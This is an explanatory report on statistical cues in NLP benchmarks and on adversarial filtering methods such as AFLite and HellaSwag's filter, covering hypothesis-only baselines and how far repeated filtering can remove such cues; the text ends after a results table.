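# Can statistical biases in NLP benchmarks ever be fully removed? The limits of repeated dataset filtering

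## What is a statistical cue in a benchmark?

A benchmark in natural language processing (NLP) is a fixed set of questions with official answers, which researchers use to measure and compare language systems. A question together with its answer is an item. In many benchmarks the answer comes from a short list, such as three categories or four options, and the official choice is the item's label. A classifier is a program that reads an item's question and picks a label. Its accuracy is the share of items it labels correctly.

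Designers want accuracy on a benchmark to measure some ability, such as understanding a text. A statistical cue is a regularity in the benchmark that helps predict the answer without that ability, which makes accuracy a less reliable measure of it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from tests of visual understanding. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which asks spatial questions about videos, have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, a similar test, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve them. A system that never sees a picture can do rather well on these questions by answering "2" and "the book".

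None of those items is wrong, since many rooms do have two chairs. The cue exists only in the collection as a whole, so proofreading individual items does not catch it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people reason about examples one at a time, while a learning algorithm picks up whatever recurs across thousands of them.

Researchers also call such cues artifacts, biases, shortcuts or spurious correlations, though they do not all define "spurious correlation" the same way.

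### Natural language inference

Much of the research on cues uses natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. Given the premise "A man is repairing a bicycle outside a shop", the hypothesis "A person is outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "The man is repairing the bicycle for his daughter" might be true, so its label is neutral. "Nobody is near the shop" cannot be true, so its label is contradiction.

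*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first very large dataset of this kind, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, each read the caption of a photo without seeing the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones the hypotheses, and each pair took its label from the kind of caption requested. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which was built by nearly the same procedure. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres of English, including fiction, telephone calls and travel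 guides.

SNLI and MultiNLI both have a training split, from which a classifier learns, and test data it has not seen. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 test pairs and 10,000 development pairs for checks along the way. No caption occurs in more than one split, so a classifier cannot do well on the test by memorising premises. But all the splits came from one collection effort with one set of instructions. Any habits the workers had will therefore appear in both the training and the test data, and a classifier that learns them in training will score higher on the test. MultiNLI has one test set from the five genres in its training data ("matched") and one from five other genres ("mismatched"). The mismatched set has different kinds of premises, but the way people wrote the hypotheses hardly changes.

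To interpret an accuracy score, one has to know what guessing would score. With three equally common labels, the chance level is 33.3%. Always giving the most common label is a slightly better strategy, and researchers usually report this majority-class score as the floor. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) reports that 3,368 of the 9,824 SNLI test pairs with an agreed label are entailments, so the floor there is 34.3%. In SICK, an older and smaller NLI dataset, the floor is 56.7% because that share of the test pairs is neutral.

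### How writers leave cues

A worker who must produce a false sentence about a caption, and then another about the next caption, soon finds a quick way to do it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, named the resulting patterns annotation artifacts and traced many of them to such habits. For every word and label they computed the pointwise mutual information,

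PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ],

which is zero when the word and the label occur together exactly as often as coincidence would have it, and grows as the word becomes more typical of the label.

The top words for contradiction included negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also included "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. For entailed hypotheses, workers used vaguer terms, turning a dog into an "animal", a guitar into an "instrument" and a beach into "outdoors", or replacing an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a detail that the caption left open, often an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. Length also differed by label. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have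 seven or fewer.

The instructions given to workers may have caused some of these patterns. The SNLI guidelines used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" as an example of a possible one. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that these examples primed the workers, who then often used "animals", "outdoors" and purpose clauses.

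Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

In one study's SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The researchers add that the procedure gave workers no guidance or incentive to write anything less obvious.

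However, Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most telling words, such as "Nobody", do not occur often. The cue in SNLI is therefore many small habits added together, and banning a list of words would remove little of it.

Hypotheses written by language models also contain statistical cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three large language models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training captions. The cues were stronger than in the human-written version, where a classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 72% accuracy, compared with between 86% and 96% on the machine-written versions. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs.

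### The partial-input test

The accuracies in that last experiment come from a partial-input test, which measures how well a model answers when an essential part of the question is missing. In the procedure Feng and colleagues describe, researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test item down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the cut training items, and measure its accuracy on the cut test items. For NLI, they usually keep the hypothesis and drop the premise. A hypothesis-only model should do little better than guessing, because it should be impossible to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise.

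In 2018 three groups independently trained models to predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone, and all three models scored far above chance. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier whose only input is which words and word pairs occur. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network that processes the words of the hypothesis in order. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that multiplies together one probability per word.

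| Model, hypothesis only | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% | not run | not run |

The neural network's MultiNLI figures are from the development sets because the test labels were not public. The floor on the development sets is almost the same.

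Some of the correct answers behind the 67% accuracy on SNLI are lucky guesses, so the share of items solvable by cues is lower than two thirds. If a model used cues to answer a share *s* of the items correctly and picked one of three labels at random for the rest, its accuracy would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/3. An accuracy of 67% then gives *s* ≈ 0.5, and the same calculation for the matched part of MultiNLI gives about 0.3. These figures are rough, because real classifiers do not divide items neatly into those they can answer from cues and those they guess at random, but they estimate the share solvable by cues better than raw accuracy does. More varied premises seem to have helped, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

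Poliak and colleagues ran their model on ten NLI datasets, and it beat the majority class on six. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had been asked to write. In another dataset, made by automatically replacing words with paraphrases, bad replacements had left some sentences ungrammatical, and the model seems to have learned to associate bad grammar with the label "not entailed". Only 20% of 50 hypotheses that it correctly labelled "not entailed" were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "entailed".

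Comparing SNLI with SICK also points to the writing procedure. Both datasets draw on the same collection of photo captions, but SICK's sentences come from applying hand-written rules to the captions. Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes model, which did well on SNLI, scored 56.7% on SICK, the same as always guessing the most common class. This evidence is suggestive at best, because SICK has only 4,500 training pairs and a classifier may need more to detect weak cues.

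The hypothesis-only test has since become routine. The *SEA-NLI* paper (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that models given only the hypothesis scored below random guessing, and cites this as a sign that simple artifacts are absent. That inference needs care, because a cue can also depend on the premise and hypothesis together, and a hypothesis-only model can't detect such a cue.

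### Two kinds of harm

A successful partial-input test proves that a cue exists, but not that models use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes. There was evidence that the NLI models of 2018 did use such cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test sets into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three leading models trained on complete pairs. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The hard items might also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue, so the gap alone does not prove that the models used it. Tsuchiya tested this more directly by taking two networks trained on complete SNLI pairs and replacing every word of the premise with a blank symbol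 at test time. One still got 54.1% right and the other 48.6%, so they had learned a way of answering that did not need the premise.

Cues do damage in two places, and Brown and colleagues separate them as training failures and evaluation failures.

Cues harm training because a model learns the cue instead of the task and then fails wherever the cue is absent or misleading. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) demonstrated this with a different cue, word overlap. In the MultiNLI training set, when every word of a hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment (2,158 cases against 261). The paper introduced a test set, HANS, in which half the examples break the rule that overlap means entailment, or one of two narrower versions of it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", even though the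 first sentence contains every word of the second. Four models with high scores on MultiNLI's own test set mostly scored under 10% on these cases, where random guessing would score 50%. Adding similar examples to the training data made the failures less severe.

Statistical cues harm measurement by making the test score overstate the model's ability. The HANS failures did not show up on MultiNLI's own test set because the overlap rule works as well there as it does in training. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) criticises the practice of testing on data distributed like the training data because it selects for models that excel at capturing arbitrary statistical patterns.

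A model may be able to do a task even when cues prevent the benchmark from showing it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found that a hypothesis-only classifier still gets 54.3% on MultiNLI, as expected, since the dataset has not changed. They also gave eight recent language models 148 new items written to avoid the best-known cues, and the models scored between 93% and 98%. So these models can draw the inferences, at least on fairly easy items. A high MultiNLI score would not have established this, because a system that relies on cues can get the same score.

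The measurement harm is the main concern here. Researchers now often test large language models on a benchmark without training them on its training split, so the training harm is less pressing than it was in 2018. But if a model can score well on a test set by using cues, the test set is a poor measure of its ability, whether or not it was trained on that split.

### From finding cues to removing them

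In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues doubted that designers should delete the items a classifier can label from cues alone. If a designer deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue for those labels instead. They thought it might be better to balance the cues across the labels than to eliminate them.

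A few months later, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering in *SWAG*, citing both of the large hypothesis-only studies as the reason. They trained classifiers to spot wrong answers by style alone, replaced the ones that were too easy to spot, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance. The resulting benchmark had 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Other designers could copy the procedure and run it again when a better classifier became available.

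The main question in this report is whether designers can eventually remove every cue by repeatedly finding stronger classifiers and removing what those classifiers exploit. The process might never end, either because each removal creates a new cue, as in the example of "no", or because a stronger classifier can always find something that earlier ones missed. The answer also depends on which classifiers are used to check for cues, since a dataset can have no cues that a word-counting program can exploit and still have many that a neural network can.

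## How does a filtering cycle find and remove cues?

In each filtering cycle, a program hides a random part of the dataset, trains a classifier called the adversary on the rest, and checks which hidden items the adversary gets right. If the adversary is too crude to do the task, its correct answers must come from luck or from regularities that both parts share. The designer removes or replaces the items it got right and repeats the test with a new random split.

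Two algorithms set the pattern for later work. Adversarial filtering, introduced with SWAG in 2018, replaces the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. AFLite, introduced a year later, deletes whole items.

### Adversarial filtering: replacing easy wrong answers

A SWAG question gives one caption from a video and the first words of the next, and asks which of four endings follows. The right ending is normally the one in the real caption. For "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", it is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". To get wrong endings, Zellers and colleagues trained a language model on books and then on captions, and used it to generate 1,023 different endings for each question. They needed that many because the filtering cycle works by swapping endings.

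The dataset uses nine of each question's 1,023 generated wrong endings at a time. Each round randomly splits the questions, with 80% for training and 20% held out. The adversary trains on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones, then scores every ending in the held-out part. A generated ending counts as easy if the real ending scores higher. For each held-out question, the program replaces two easy endings with unused ones that the adversary scores higher. The next round uses a new split, so every question is held out at some point over many rounds. The goal is a dataset on which the adversary makes many errors however it is split into training and test data.

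The SWAG adversary was a committee of four small models:

- a network that received only the lengths of the texts and the language model's estimates of how predictable their words were
- a model that averaged the meanings of the words, ignoring their order
- a network that looked at short runs of two to five words
- a network that read the 100 most common words in order and saw only the part of speech of every other word

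To save time, the first 100 rounds used only the network that took lengths and predictability estimates as input. Lowering that network's accuracy had little effect on the committee's. The committee's accuracy started at around 60%, fell substantially only after the other three models joined the cycle, and ended near chance.

Zellers and colleagues chose all four models because they pick up style. They assumed that style should not predict what happens next in a video, so they treated anything the committee could exploit as a cue. They decided to be conservative and filter on style alone, knowing that this left other cues in place. For example, a classifier could reject the ending "riding a horse using a hose" without reading the question, because it is unlikely after any caption.

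Crowd workers then had to check the endings, because the cycle tends to keep generated endings that resemble real ones, and some of those are good answers. The workers saw the real ending mixed with five generated ones, rated each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The real ending was among their two choices 73.7% of the time. In those cases it became the right answer, and the wrong options came from generated endings that the worker had called neither best nor gibberish.

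The cycle stops when the adversary's accuracy levels off, which may happen well above chance. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor to SWAG built with a much stronger adversary, BERT, a large neural network pretrained on books and Wikipedia. On endings from SWAG's old language model, BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% (chance was 25%). On endings from a better language model, GPT, it fell below 30%. The cycle can only choose among the endings it has, so if the adversary can classify nearly all of them as machine-written, filtering can't remove the cues it relies on.

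The human check can also undo some of the filtering. On HellaSwag's video questions, people initially chose the right ending 60% of the time and BERT 25.5%. After several rounds of replacing wrong endings that workers found realistic, human accuracy rose to 94%, but BERT's accuracy rose too.

### AFLite: deleting predictable items

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of replacement options, which many datasets do not have. It also retrains the adversary every round, which takes a lot of computation when the adversary is as large as BERT. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, to avoid both problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) later gave it a formal basis and tested it more widely. The algorithm, in the 2020 paper's notation, runs as follows.

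1. Train a large neural network on a small share of the dataset and discard that share. Run the network once over every remaining item and store the item's embedding, the list of numbers with which the network represents the text.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part of *t* items and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings in the training part. Such a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and picks a label from the total. Record its predictions for the held-out items. Do all this *m* times, with a new split each time.
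3. Give every item *i* a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct:

 score(*i*) = correct held-out predictions for *i* / all held-out predictions for *i*

4. Delete the *k* items with the highest scores, but only items that score at least a threshold τ.
5. Return to step 2 with the items that are left.

The loop stops when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size *n*, or when fewer than *k* items reach the threshold in a round, in which case it deletes those items before stopping. The method takes little compute because the large network runs only once and each later round trains only linear classifiers.

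### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has six items and two labels, contradiction and neutral, and each item has been held out four times. Let *k* = 2, τ = 0.75 and *n* = 2. The round-two scores are invented to show what rescoring can do.

| Item | Correct in round one | Score | Result | Correct in round two | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | deleted | | | |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | deleted | | | |
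| C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | kept | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | kept |
| D | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | kept | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | kept |
| E | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | kept | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | deleted |
| F | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | kept | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | kept |

Round one deletes A and B. C also reaches the threshold, but the round can delete only two items. Deleting C next based on its old score would be a mistake, because the classifiers that produced that score could still learn from A and B.

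Suppose that every item except D contains the word "no", that A, B and C are contradictions, and that E and F are neutral. In round one, most of the items with "no" are contradictions. The classifiers learn that association, so they label A, B and C correctly and E and F incorrectly. After the filter deletes A and B, two of the three remaining items with "no" are neutral, so the association can reverse. C becomes hard to predict and E becomes easy. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this effect when they doubted that deletion would work. By rescoring, the filter can catch some of these new cues. In round two only E reaches the threshold, and since one is fewer than *k*, the filter deletes E and stops without scoring C, D and F again.

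Rescoring makes a large difference. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, that pairs one true and one false answer to each question. Its filter, Audit-Prune, resembles AFLite but uses six simple features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations, and deletes one pair at a time. The paper measured the remaining cues by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random true answer above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and the full set of 790 pairs had an AUC of 0.715. When the filter rescored the pairs after every deletion, it reached its target of 0.51 with 401 pairs left. When it scored all pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

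Le Bras and colleagues made a similar comparison on SNLI. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 72.1% on a version filtered by one model in a single pass and 62.6% on an AFLite version of the same size. The two filtering methods differ in both the number of passes and the number of models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescoring.

### The ideal filter and why AFLite only approximates it

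AFLite approximates the solution to a precise problem. Let *D* be the full dataset, Φ the features (here, the embeddings) and *M* a classifier family, such as all linear classifiers. For any subset *S* of the dataset, let *R*(Φ, *S*, *M*) be the accuracy one should expect from training a classifier in *M* on part of *S* and testing it on the rest. Le Bras and colleagues call this quantity the representation bias. The ideal filter finds

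argmin *R*(Φ, *S*, *M*), over all *S* ⊆ *D* with |*S*| ≥ *n*,

that is, the subset of at least *n* items on which the held-out accuracy is lowest. The minimum size matters because otherwise the best solution might be a handful of items.

Even calculating *R* for one subset is a problem, because it is an average over all the ways of splitting that subset, and their number grows exponentially with its size. Le Bras and colleagues get around this by rearranging the average. If all held-out parts of a given size are equally likely, then

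*R*(Φ, *S*, *M*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ score(*i*), summed over the items *i* in *S*,

where score(*i*) is now the expected share of correct predictions over all possible splits. The representation bias is simply the average predictability score, and *m* random splits are enough to estimate it. In the worked example, the estimate for the original six items is 3.5/6, or about 0.58.

Finding the best subset is much harder. A dataset of only 100 items has about 10²⁹ subsets of 50, and each would have to be scored separately, because an item's score depends on which other items are present. A faster exact method may exist, but nobody has offered a practical one. Namjoo and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for AUC as open.

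AFLite works greedily. In each round, it deletes the highest-scoring items without checking how their removal will change the other scores, and it never puts an item back. Le Bras and colleagues considered looking one step ahead, which would mean retraining without each candidate group, but decided that the greedy method worked well enough without the extra computation. They also described deleting one item at a time and choosing items at random with probability proportional to their scores, but left experiments on these alternatives to future work.

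Nobody knows how far AFLite's subsets are from the best ones. Audit-Prune offers some indirect evidence that greedy deletion removes more than it needs to. Once the AUC reaches its target, Audit-Prune tries to restore each deleted pair and keeps those that do not push the AUC back above the target. This step often recovers 50 or more pairs from a benchmark of 790.

### How WinoGrande was built

Sakaguchi and colleagues developed AFLite to build WinoGrande, a large successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge. The original challenge has 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. The questions come in pairs called twins. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Twins share almost all their words but have opposite answers, so most individual words don't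 help predict the answer.

For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote about 77,000 such questions. To reduce repetition, the researchers assigned each worker a random how-to article and asked for twins that included a word from it. Three other workers checked each question. It passed if most of them chose the right answer, they agreed that one option was clearly better, and the words right around the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 53,000 passed.

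Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa on the task, discarded them, and computed embeddings for the other 47,000. They then ran AFLite with *m* = 64 splits per round, *t* = 10,000 training items, *k* = 500 and τ = 0.75. AFLite kept 12,282 questions, about a quarter of the 47,000, which they divided into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing.

These settings imply that the run took roughly 70 rounds, at 500 deletions each, and trained about 4,500 linear classifiers. The minimum dataset size in this version is the 10,000 items needed to train each classifier. More than 12,000 questions were left, so the threshold rule must have ended the run. The scores also became less reliable as the dataset shrank. Each classifier still trained on 10,000 items, so the number of held-out predictions per question fell from about 50 in the first round to about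 a dozen in the last.

To check the result, the researchers took the direction in which the embeddings varied most and measured how differently the two answers were distributed along it. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Filtering reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12. Random deletion reduced it only to 2.51, and deleting twins whose individual words gave away the answer reduced it only to 2.42. The filter therefore removed something that word counts do not detect. But the check used the same embeddings as the filter, so it does not show whether the answers would still be distributed differently in another network's embeddings.

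One deleted pair of twin sentences described a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. The task is to decide whether "them" means the balls or the blocks. The positive word, "exciting", describes the balls the monkey loved, and the negative word, "dull", describes the blocks it ignored. Sakaguchi and colleagues regard this match in sentiment as a cue that belongs to the structure of the sentence and not to any single word.

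AFLite treats the two questions in a pair as separate items, so it sometimes deleted one and kept the other. About a third of the remaining questions are unpaired, so their words no longer have the balance that the paired design gave them.

Designers usually filter the dataset before dividing it into training and test data, as they did here. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes a variant in which the linear classifiers train only on training items, and the program deletes the test items that they easily classify correctly.

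### A test with planted cues

Nobody has a complete list of the cues in a real benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether a filter removed the right items. For this reason, Le Bras and colleagues also made artificial datasets in which they planted the cue. Each item was a point on a plane, and its label depended on which of two concentric circular regions it belonged to. A linear classifier cannot separate the regions because it can only draw a straight boundary, but a classifier called a support vector machine can separate them with a curved one.

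The researchers then gave every point extra features. In each class, these features followed a pattern typical of the class for 75% of the points and were random noise for the rest. The pattern made the task solvable with a straight boundary, just as style can make a reading question solvable without reading. AFLite filtered four datasets that differed in how far apart the regions were. The figures are average accuracies over ten runs, and chance is about 50%.

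| Separation | Linear, before | Linear, after | Curved, before | Curved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

The linear classifier fell almost to chance, while the nonlinear one lost 6 to 13 points but could still do the task. This loss is not surprising, since the nonlinear classifier had also benefited from the cue and the filtered datasets were smaller.

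This is good evidence that the loop removes a cue that its own classifiers can exploit. However, the setup favoured AFLite because a linear classifier could not do the real task at all, so whenever it predicted a label reliably, the planted cue was the reason. In a language benchmark, an item can be predictable either because it contains a cue or because it is an easy instance of the real task.

### Predictable for a good reason

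The predictability score is the same in both cases because it records only how often the classifiers were right, not why. SWAG reduced this problem by using classifiers that could detect little besides style. AFLite's classifiers are simple too, but they work on embeddings from a large network that has already trained on the task. If that network has learned some of the ability the benchmark is meant to test, its embeddings will reflect that ability, and AFLite will delete items the network solves legitimately.

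Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may remove genuinely easy examples. AFLite deleted an SNLI item with the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". The hypothesis repeats words from the premise, which is a known cue for entailment, but it also plainly follows from the premise. Even the monkey question is disputable, because people do prefer to play with things they find exciting, and knowing that is arguably the common sense that WinoGrande should test.

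Items with very low predictability scores pose the opposite problem. AFLite keeps them, although a classifier may keep missing the official answer because that answer is wrong. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tracked RoBERTa's confidence in each item's official answer during training. Items that were easy for RoBERTa tended to be easy for people too, and those it persistently got wrong were often mislabelled. In one WinoGrande question, Amy's handwriting was meticulous and Cynthia's sloppy because one of them was careless. The official answer is Amy, but it should be Cynthia. Their measure differs from the predictability score because it comes from items the model was training on, but AFLite can also fail to distinguish hard questions from mislabelled ones.

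A filter aimed at known cues avoids some of this ambiguity. Namjoo and colleagues compared AFLite with Audit-Prune on TruthfulQA, with each keeping 476 pairs. The AUC for their six surface features was 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after Audit-Prune, compared with 0.715 after random deletion. They attribute the difference to AFLite deleting whatever the embeddings make easy, whatever the reason. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it used the same six features to choose its deletions, and a targeted filter cannot detect cues outside its list. It can also delete good items. Questions about misconceptions often call for a negative answer, so in TruthfulQA a negation may be part of a correct reply and not just a habit of style.

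Some recent benchmarks use a simpler procedure under a similar name. For one of its tests, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept only questions that five language models all failed to answer correctly. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of exam questions with images, ran four models in turn and deleted every question that any of them got right. This filter and the removal of duplicates left 3,466 of 68,214 questions. The models did not first train on part of the benchmark, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a cue and may only mean that the model knew the answer. *KMMMU* describes the filter as a way to select difficult questions, and relies on official answer keys and human checks to establish that the questions are valid.

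## What happened when stronger classifiers met the filtered benchmarks?

### BERT and SWAG

When SWAG came out in 2018, the best model, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2%, while a majority vote of five crowd workers scored 88%. ESIM+ELMo combined a network designed for natural language inference with a pretrained system for representing words in context. Later that year, BERT beat ESIM+ELMo by 27.1 points, according to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model. That put BERT at about 86%, two points below the crowd workers.

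The SWAG paper had already reported signs of remaining bias. The filter had brought its committee of four small models close to the 25% chance level, but when Zellers and colleagues tested other models on the endings alone, one that used ELMo scored about 43%. They warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because the committee could detect only style. For 100 questions that ESIM+ELMo had answered wrongly, they also asked crowd workers why the official ending was better than the model's choice. About a third of the reasons were that the model's choice was garbled or would be implausible after any caption. A model could therefore improve its SWAG score by getting better at rejecting such sentences, without getting better at predicting what happens next in a video.

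The HellaSwag paper (Zellers et al.) tested how much BERT relied on context and word order by training and testing it on altered copies of SWAG. BERT scored 86.7% on the complete questions and 74.8% when it saw only the endings. Shuffling the words within each ending, with the context left in place, lowered its score by less than 10 points. With the context removed and the words shuffled, it scored 60.4%, still more than ESIM+ELMo had scored on the complete questions.

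Some of those answers were lucky guesses. After the correction used for SNLI, adjusted for four options instead of three, BERT could answer about 66% of the questions from the endings alone, and 47% when the words in those endings were shuffled. So BERT could answer nearly half of SWAG knowing only which words each ending contained.

A partial-input test can't show that BERT relied on these cues when it also had the context. Better evidence comes from moving the trained model to other questions. BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, which has the same format, and 28% on the part of HellaSwag taken from the how-to site WikiHow, a kind of text that SWAG lacks. *CODAH* (2019) reports a similar fall on questions that people wrote in SWAG's format. BERT trained on SWAG scored 84.2% on SWAG and 41.3% on CODAH. The CODAH writers were trying to write questions that models get wrong, so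 part of the drop may be plain difficulty. But BERT reached 67.5% after training on only about 2,200 CODAH questions, so the much larger SWAG training set had taught it little that carried over. (Some of that 67.5% probably comes from cues in CODAH itself, where BERT scored 52.2% from the answers alone.)

The amount of training BERT needed also fits this account. With 64 SWAG examples, it beat ESIM+ELMo, which had trained on all 73,000, but it needed more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. Zellers and colleagues conclude that BERT is a "rapid surface learner" that mostly used its training on SWAG to learn patterns peculiar to that dataset.

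### Running the filter again with BERT

Running adversarial filtering again with BERT as the adversary brought BERT's accuracy close to chance only when GPT wrote the endings. With SWAG's old endings, its accuracy stayed near 75%. Both runs used the same adversary, so the difference came from the replacement endings available to the filter.

A better generator does not solve the problem either, as the WikiHow part of HellaSwag shows. Zellers and colleagues generated endings of one, two and three sentences and filtered each set with BERT. BERT's accuracy started between 70% and 90%, and filtering lowered it to 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two and 50% on three. Longer endings are easier for both BERT and people because each extra sentence gives the generator another chance to make a mistake they can spot. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, where crowd workers were right 93.5%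 of the time before any human filtering. They call this a Goldilocks zone, in which people see that the wrong endings are nonsense but the classifier mostly does not.

Repeated filtering reduced classifier accuracy to chance only on the video captions, which supply 25,000 of HellaSwag's 70,000 questions. On the other 45,000, accuracy was still well above chance when filtering stopped. HellaSwag accepted this to keep the questions answerable by people.

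On the finished HellaSwag test set, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. ESIM+ELMo, which had scored 59% on SWAG, scored 33.3%. Zellers and colleagues say that making the dataset hard for BERT seems to have made it hard for every other model too. However, every other model they tested was weaker than BERT-Large, so the result could not show how hard HellaSwag would be for a stronger one.

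HellaSwag estimated how a stronger model would do by filtering the WikiHow questions with weaker adversaries and then testing BERT-Large on the result. Filtering with the old SWAG committee hardly lowered BERT-Large's accuracy. Filtering with BERT-Base, which has a third of BERT-Large's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), lowered it to 63%, compared with about 41% when BERT-Large itself was the filter. The paper interprets the 63% as a sign that a stronger model would do better but would not solve the task. One can also read it as a warning, because a single step up in model size recovered about 20 points.

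The paper also extrapolated from the models of 2019 and estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take over 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. It proposed that if models solved HellaSwag anyway, designers should build another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and adversary of the day, and repeat this as models improve. On this view, the task itself, rather than one dataset, is solved only when nobody can build another such dataset.

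That proposal depends on generators that keep making mistakes. If a generator's endings are mostly sensible, human checkers have to reject most of them because they would also be acceptable answers, which leaves few wrong options for the next round. A designer could then be unable to create more rounds because machines write well, which is different from being able to predict what happens next.

### AFLite with three adversaries

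Because AFLite deletes items, it needs no generator, and this makes it a cleaner test of what a stronger adversary adds. Le Bras and colleagues made three filtered versions of SNLI, each using embeddings from a different network. The weakest network was ESIM with GloVe, which are older word representations that ignore context. The others were BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained new models on each version and tested them on held-out items from that version.

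| | Full SNLI | ESIM+GloVe filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whole pairs | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT, whole pairs | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training items left | 550,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

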